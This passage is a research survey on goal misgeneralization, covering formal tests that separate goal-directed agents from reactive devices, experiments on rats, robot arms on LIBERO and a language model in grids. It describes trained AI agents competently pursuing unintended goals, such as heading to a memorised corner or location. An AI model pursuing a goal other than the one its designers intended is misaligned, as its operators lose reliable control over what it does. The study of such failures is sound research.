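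Three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett show that describing a system by its goal is more useful for some systems than for others. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still need physics to explain the shape of its path. We can describe a thermostat about equally well by its goal or by its mechanism. For the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

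Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this idea. It has four steps:

1. **List possible goals.** For each goal R, calculate the probability that an agent pursuing it would take the observed path τ, and weight the result by a prior η(R), which is how plausible the goal was beforehand. The weighted sum is p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R).
2. **List possible devices.** These are rules d that react to what is in front of them and have no destination. Their weighted sum is p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d).
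3. **Compare the two.** If agents and devices are equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the path came from an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).
4. **Check the reward.** The policy misgeneralizes its goal if p_agt is larger than p_dev on average in the test levels and the reward is low.

In a made-up example of the comparison, a mouse walks ten steps along a straight corridor to a dead end, in a maze with 100 equally plausible destinations. If the mouse is heading for the dead end and every mistake rate ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of ten correct steps is the average of (1 − ε)¹⁰, which is 1/11. Multiplying by the prior of 1/100 gives 1/1,100.

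In Orseau and colleagues' set of devices, a rule depends on the last move and the square ahead. The probability of repeating the first move rises with the evidence, from 1/4 to 2/5 to 3/6 and so on, and the product over ten steps is 1/286. That gives the mouse only about a 21 per cent probability of being an agent, because the rule "keep going" explains the walk well enough.

If the corridor winds instead, and the mouse goes two steps right, two up, two right, two down and two right, the agent's figure is still about 1/1,100. The device's figure falls to about 1/179,000, because the mouse twice met a wall after moving right and turned up one time and down the other. The probability of an agent is now over 99 per cent.

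In CoinRun, "press right and react to obstacles" could be a good device description of the agent. None of the researchers discussed here has calculated the two sums for a trained CoinRun agent. The case that the agent is pursuing a destination is stronger in Maze, because the routes wind.

### The test on a 20-by-20 grid

Langosco and colleagues did the calculation for four kinds of simulated walk on a 20-by-20 grid. In the table, a smaller −log p means the description fits the walk better.

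| Case | Scripted walk | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random steps from a new start, joining the memorised route if it crosses it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
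| Robust | Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method separates the capability failure from the other three. It gives the robust walk and the misgeneralizing walk the same probability because both have a destination, so only the reward distinguishes them. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low reward". Without a definition, it is unclear whether a mouse that gets the cheese in 71 per cent of informative mazes has low reward.

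The result tests the formula, not trained agents, because the researchers scripted every walk. They also made the capability failure easy to recognise by using random steps, which fit no destination. Real agents often fail by repeating themselves, and an agent stuck in one spot could be mistaken for one whose goal is to stay there.

The answer also depends on the priors. Langosco and colleagues gave every accessible square the same weight as a possible goal. In the straight-corridor example, reducing the number of possible destinations from 100 to 10 raises the probability that the mouse is an agent from 21 to 72 per cent, although its behaviour is the same. They acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

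Orseau and colleagues call their result subjective for this reason. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) traces the idea to Dennett's view that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is a goal-directed agent. It also notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how well a system's decisions can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising a stated goal, with any level of competence. This does not require a list of devices. A mouse that carefully avoids the cheese can score as highly for the cheese goal as one that seeks it, because neither behaviour is likely to be an accident.

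Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise measures of goal-directedness. If a maze contains no cheese, every walk is equally good at getting cheese, so behaviour can't reveal whether the mouse is looking for it. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. They also describe a method by Everitt and others that would help with the skill objection. It measures what an agent can do, calculates the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and compares the agent's actual behaviour with that.

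### Can behaviour alone separate goals from skills?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a failed test can't show whether an agent has the wrong goal or lacks a skill without further assumptions. They describe a policy as the result of a planner turning a reward function into actions. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

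Applied to a mouse that always goes to the corner, this allows at least three accounts:

- It values the corner and plans well.
- It values the cheese, but its planner always leads it to the corner.
- It values avoiding the corner, and its planner always does the opposite of what would be best.

All three accounts produce the same moves in every maze, so more test mazes would not tell them apart. Preferring the simplest account does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd accounts are among the simplest, and that reversing both the reward and the planner in an account gives another of similar complexity.

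They wrote about inferring human preferences, but their theorem applies to any policy. Researchers who read a failed test as a wrong goal therefore assume that the agent plans reasonably well. That assumption is fair in Maze, where the mouse solves one maze after another on its way to the corner. Researchers can also use evidence other than the agent's moves, such as its internal channels or how quickly it learns to fetch the object.

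*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) assumes an agent that stays capable in new settings. Its proof, like the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, shows that good results in training do not rule out a wrong goal when that goal and the intended one favour the same behaviour there. So an agent can have a wrong goal without lacking any skill, but the proof does not show how often this happens.

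### Which wrong goal is it?

Even a competent agent's path usually fits several goals. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online post, points out that an agent that always travels right would match one that heads for the end of the level unless the start or the end moved. It might also be moving away from its starting point. The mirrored CoinRun level described earlier would single out an agent that always moves right, and a level that starts beside the end wall would single out one that moves away from the start:

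| Level | Always moves right | Heads for the end of the level | Moves away from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored, with the start on the right | Pushes against the starting wall | Runs left | Runs left |
| Ordinary, but starting beside the end wall | Pushes against the end wall | Stays there | Runs left |

An agent heading for the end of the mirrored level might not recognise the end wall. *Understanding RL Vision* found features in the CoinRun network that respond specifically to left-facing walls, and a mirrored end wall would face right.

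In Maze, the mouse normally starts in the bottom-left corner, so the top-right corner is also the farthest from the start. If the mouse started in the top left instead, a mouse heading for the top-right corner would still go there, while one heading for the farthest corner would go to the bottom right.

Letting the game continue after the agent collects the coin would instead test whether the agent pursues only the coin or collects it on its way to the end of the level. The agent would have a reason to keep running only in the second case.

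Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goals can be refined in this way indefinitely. A mouse that reaches moved cheese might want that particular cheese, any cheese or just one of its ingredients. As with colour and shape, researchers only need to distinguish between goals that would lead to different behaviour where they intend to use the agent.

### Is the distinction worth keeping?

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) says that goal and capability failures are often hard to tell apart, and that in real settings a wrong goal may itself cause a capability failure. It also says that systems whose skills fail along with their goals are unlikely to be deployed, and that the examples known at the time conclusively showed only behavioural goals, not goals inside the network.

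In some agents, the two kinds of failure share a cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. A bad estimate can make an agent choose an unsuitable target and fail to reach it, so better estimates reduce both problems. The paper still calls the distinction between them a sensible abstraction for describing behaviour.

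Other critics object to the word "misgeneralization" because it suggests that the agent missed the one natural way to generalise. A mouse that goes to the corner has generalised consistently from its training mazes. Defenders reply that the word is relative to what the designer intended, as when a programmer says that a program did the wrong thing. Brown and Young avoid the issue by studying "goal generalisation" and asking whether the training sequence predicts what an agent will pursue, whether or not anyone intended it.

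The main argument for distinguishing a wrong goal from a missing skill is that the remedies differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how its world works. If the agent fails because this model is inaccurate, improving the model should help. If it competently pursues the wrong goal, improving the model may do nothing or may make the agent better at reaching the wrong place.

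## What happens when animals, robots and language models take the same test?

The result depends mainly on how each learner was trained. In one experiment, rats that always found food in the same arm of a maze still went to that arm after a week of training, but after two weeks most of them repeated their usual turn instead. Robot models trained to copy human demonstrations mostly failed once the objects moved, and the robots sometimes reached for the old spot. A language model given its goal in words moved toward the goal square in grids with many different layouts.

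These experiments share a design, but they do not test the same thing:

| Learner | How it learned | What stayed the same in training | What the test changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game agent | Reward, over hundreds of millions of steps | The object's place | The object's place |
| Rat in a plus-maze | Food, over one to three weeks | The food's place and the rat's starting arm | The starting arm |
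| Robot model | Copying human demonstrations | Almost the whole layout | The objects' places |
| Language model | General training, with no practice on these grids | Nothing specific to the grids | The goal's place and the walls |

### Rats in a plus-maze

*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) traces the design to the 1940s. The psychologist Clark Hull thought that animals learn to link a stimulus to a response, such as turning right at a junction. Edward Tolman thought that they learn where things are and use this knowledge to reach a goal. Under either theory, a rat would learn the route if its starting point and the food always stayed in the same places, so its success could not show which theory was right.

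In 1948 Blodgett and McCutchan trained rats in a plus-shaped maze, always with the same starting arm and the same food arm. The only landmark was a reflective disc just outside the maze. For the test, they moved the disc to the opposite side of the room. Most rats still made their usual turn. Like the end wall in CoinRun, the disc was a landmark that had always gone with the reward.

Later experimenters left the room as it was and started the rat from the opposite arm. Suppose a rat has always started in the north arm and found food in the west arm, which is on its right when it reaches the junction. From the south arm, the west arm is on its left. A rat that has learned where the food is (a place learner) turns left, while a rat that has learned to turn right (a response learner) does so again and ends up in the east arm.

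This test separated the corner policy from the route policy in the five-by-five grid. Both kinds of rat have a positional habit, as the term is used for game agents. The food stays in its usual arm, so the test can't show whether a rat would follow food to a new place.

### Why the day of the test matters

Packard and McGaugh (1996) gave the same rats this test twice, as Mark Packard describes in *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*. Most rats were place learners after seven days of training, but most were response learners after another seven. The training task had not changed, and both strategies led to the food, so success in training could not have revealed the switch.

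Before each test, the researchers injected some rats with lidocaine, an anaesthetic that briefly switches off a small area of the brain. Other rats received an injection without the drug.

| Injection | First test | Second test, after extended training |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | Mostly place learners | Mostly response learners |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | Place learning blocked | Still response learners |
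| Lidocaine in the caudate-putamen | Still place learners | Place learners again |

The bottom right cell is the most surprising. The rats still remembered where the food was, and they went there again when the caudate-putamen was inactivated. So a behavioural test shows which strategy controls the animal's movements at that moment, but the animal may have learned others too.

In a follow-up experiment, Packard (1999) injected glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use for signalling, after early training sessions. Rats that received it in the hippocampus were still mostly place learners at the later test, while rats that received it in the caudate-putamen were already mostly response learners at the early one. Rats trained for the same number of days can therefore form different habits.

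For a trained agent, this suggests saving copies of the network at intervals and running the moved-object test on each one, including copies saved after the training score has levelled off. In one grid game, agents also gradually stopped following the dish with longer training, but some of the training levels penalised following it. The rats' behaviour changed even though their training never penalised either strategy.

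Networks are also easier to test repeatedly than rats, because a frozen copy can run through thousands of test levels without changing. A rat may learn something from the test itself, for example that the east arm is empty, and take that into the next week of training.

### The switch does not always happen

Goodman lists many exceptions to the shift from place learning to turn learning. Rats that had to do a separate memory task during training did not shift. Stress favours turning, and a room with many visible objects favours learning the place. Rats also learn a place faster when trials are 30 seconds apart than when they are 15 to 30 minutes apart, but they learn a turn faster with the longer interval.

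In water mazes, where rats swim to a hidden platform, some studies found no initial preference between turn and place, and others found that rats relied on the turn first and switched to the place later. Goodman suggests that the stress of swimming may explain part of this.

*Reversal Learning and Associative Memory Impairments in a BACHD Rat Model*, which studied rats bred as a model of Huntington's disease, also found a different pattern. It tested rats on days 8, 16 and 23, and the table gives the share that repeated the old turn.

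| Rats | Day 8 | Day 16 | Day 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, two months old | 73% | 67% | 64% |
| Disease model, two months old | 77% | 57% | 67% |
| Healthy, six months old | 73% | 34% | 43% |
| Disease model, six months old | 50% | 50% | 60% |

At first, most of the healthy rats repeated the turn, the opposite of Packard and McGaugh's result. The older healthy rats seemed to shift towards choosing the place later, but the change between the first and last tests was not statistically significant. A rat choosing at random would repeat the turn half the time, so shares such as 57 or 43 per cent are weak evidence of any preference.

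The study counted only rats that had chosen well in every training session and correctly in the last two trials before the test. This filter also makes sense for game agents, because it removes learners that never acquired the skill.

In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle wrote, "A rat in a maze will use all relevant cues". He concluded that rats are not by nature place learners or response learners. The grid games support a similar view of networks, since making the dish easier to read was enough to make agents follow it.

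### A platform that moves

The closest animal counterpart to the moved cheese is a version of the Morris water task. A rat swims in a pool to a platform with a visible marker, and the experimenter then moves the platform. The rat can swim to the marker or use distant objects in the room to find the platform's old location.

In *Evidence for Cooperative, Sequential Interaction Between Hippocampal- and Dorsolateral Striatal-Dependent Navigation Strategies*, Rice (2011) used this design with rats that had damage to one of two brain areas. Earlier work in the same laboratory suggested that rats use the distant objects first and then the marker within a single trial.

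If so, the rat sets off towards the old place and turns to the platform later. It would be classed as following the platform if scored by where it ends up, but as having a positional habit if scored by its first direction. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied may do something similar when it heads for the top right but takes the cheese if it comes close. Recording both the first direction and the final destination would reveal such mixed strategies.

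### Robot arms

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations in almost the same layout, and the models learn by imitating them.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test uses the same tasks as training and moves the objects so little that the change is hard to see. A model can therefore score well by repeating a movement it has memorised. They built a test that changes one thing at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings.

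Three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, had all scored above 90 per cent on the standard test. When the objects were in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on the LIBERO-Goal tasks, and π0.5 scored 38 per cent. In another test, which moved the object by increasing amounts, OpenVLA and π0 always failed beyond 0.2 units on the benchmark's scale, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4.

Unlike a CoinRun agent, a robot rarely succeeds by accident, because it has to grip the right object and carry it somewhere. Its success rate therefore needs little correction.

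### Did the arm reach for the old place?

Zhou and colleagues report that when they moved the object even a little, the robot arm still went to the object's position in the demonstrations. When they removed the salad dressing, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup in its place, the arm picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with random letters made almost no difference to the movement.

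These are descriptions of example runs, with no count of how many failed runs ended at the old place. A score of zero could also include runs where the arm went to the right place but failed to grip the object. Removing the bottle gives weaker evidence than moving it, because it is unclear what a robot pursuing the bottle should do when there isn't one.

Some researchers attribute the failures to a lack of skill. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a new model, w²VLA, on LIBERO-Plus, another extension of the benchmark. Changing the layout of the objects lowered its success rate by 21.3 points to 67.3 per cent. The paper attributes this drop to the model's limited ability to adapt its movements to placements it had not seen in training. If so, the robot may be trying to reach the object but unable to produce the right movement.

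It is also unclear whether the arm heads for a place or replays a stored movement. A stored sequence can work in LIBERO, though not in the Procgen games, because LIBERO's layout hardly changes. In the rat experiments, researchers distinguished the two by moving the start. LIBERO-Plus includes changes to the robot's starting position, which could do the same. If the objects stay put, an arm that heads for the usual place should still succeed, while one that replays a movement should miss.

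### What newer robot models score

Average scores hide the problem. A robot that repeats its old movement still succeeds when the instruction is reworded or the bottle is a different colour, so these tests resemble the mazes with the cheese on the way to the corner. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports that OpenVLA scores 52 per cent overall on LIBERO-PRO, although it solves none of the tests that move the objects or change the task.

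*HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) shows the same gap in a newer model. After training on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, the model scored 93 per cent with reworded instructions and 18 per cent with moved objects. Its average over four kinds of change was 51 per cent, close to π0.5's 53 per cent. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) also summarises each group of tasks by the mean of the same four kinds of change, but readers need the separate scores.

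The best results with moved objects come from a model whose training data included the objects in many different positions. Singh and Kanjilal, who work at the robotics company ragento.ai, generated about 132,600 new demonstrations from the human demonstrations. For each, they put the objects in new positions, in most attempts anywhere within the robot's reach, and adjusted the recorded movements to match. They kept only the demonstrations that still completed the task in simulation.

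Their model, RageVLA, also uses a separate network that finds the objects in the picture and passes on their positions. With moved objects it scored 94 per cent on one group of tasks, 53 on another and 51 on a third. No earlier vision-language-action model in the comparison exceeded 20 per cent on any of the three. On the fourth group, LIBERO-Goal, it did not beat the best earlier model.

RageVLA had practised with objects all over the table, so its results show that varied training works better than fixed layouts, but not that a robot can follow an object into an area where it has never seen one. The scores also come from a single training seed.

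Another experiment shows that the model uses the list of positions it receives to guide the arm. The researchers left the objects in their usual places and the camera images correct, but shuffled the list. Success fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent over 200 episodes, whereas a model that replayed stored movements would have been unaffected. When the researchers instead moved the target object by 28 centimetres, the model still succeeded in 86.5 per cent of episodes.

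Singh and Kanjilal also mention a different approach, ASPIRE, in which a large language model writes and debugs a program for each robot task. ASPIRE also reportedly has a high success rate when objects move. A program that looks up the object's position before each movement won't go back to an old position unless its writer coded one in.

### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a navigation task to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. They showed the model the whole of each grid as text, with a symbol for every square, and told it to reach the goal square one move at a time.

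The grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from completely open to maze-like. The researchers generated 10 grids for each combination of size and wall density, 300 in all, and ran the model 10 times in each. They calculated how often it chose a move on a shortest route to the goal.

In open grids, every move was on a shortest route, compared with 67 per cent of moves in the most maze-like grids. The share also fell as the grids got larger, from 97 per cent in the smallest to 79 per cent in the largest. The model therefore pursues the goal square but makes more mistakes when the route is harder to work out.

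The researchers looked for a bias towards particular positions by reflecting each grid, rotating it, flipping it along its diagonal, or swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. This test would reveal a habit of heading for one corner if most of the original goals had been there. But if the original goals were already spread in all directions, a model that was better at moving right than left would do better on some changed grids and worse on others, and the differences could cancel out. Scoring each direction separately would reveal this bias.

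The model was more easily distracted by an object. Some grids had an added key that opened nothing. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another test, two routes were equally short and one had the useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs.

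Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The mice in *Keys and Chests* also collected too many keys, but they had learned this from rewards in that game, while the language model had received no rewards in the grids.

They also trained small networks to recover how the model represents the grid from its internal activity. The recovered maps were rough, but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. Some failures may therefore occur because the model encodes the wrong positions, although a wrong move can also match a rough map by chance.

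The evidence is weaker than for the cheese channels in the maze network, because changing the activity in a single layer did not change the model's moves. The researchers had to change all the layers at once.

### Why the language model's result is a different kind of result

Unlike the mouse in the moved-cheese experiment, GPT-OSS-20B was told its goal instead of having to learn it from rewards, and no earlier grids had taught it to expect the goal in a particular place. Its success shows that it can follow an instruction to go to a marked square, but not that it would resist a positional habit.

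A closer match would be to train the language model further on grids where the goal is always in the top-right corner, and then move the goal. Arghal and colleagues did not try this. The robot results give some reason to think the model might do badly. OpenVLA and π0 were built on large models with broad earlier training, yet both failed when objects were moved after they had trained in nearly fixed layouts. But those robots had to learn precise movements by imitation, while the language model only has to choose between four directions.

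A language model can also fail when it can't see the whole grid. Arghal and colleagues hid distant squares until the agent came near them, and GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and returned to dead ends it had already found. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model from 2025, didn't hit walls but also revisited squares unnecessarily. It reasoned mostly about the next step and largely ignored earlier moves. Arghal and colleagues left these grids out of the main study because they could not tell whether an agent failed because it lacked the goal or because it lacked the skill to reach it.
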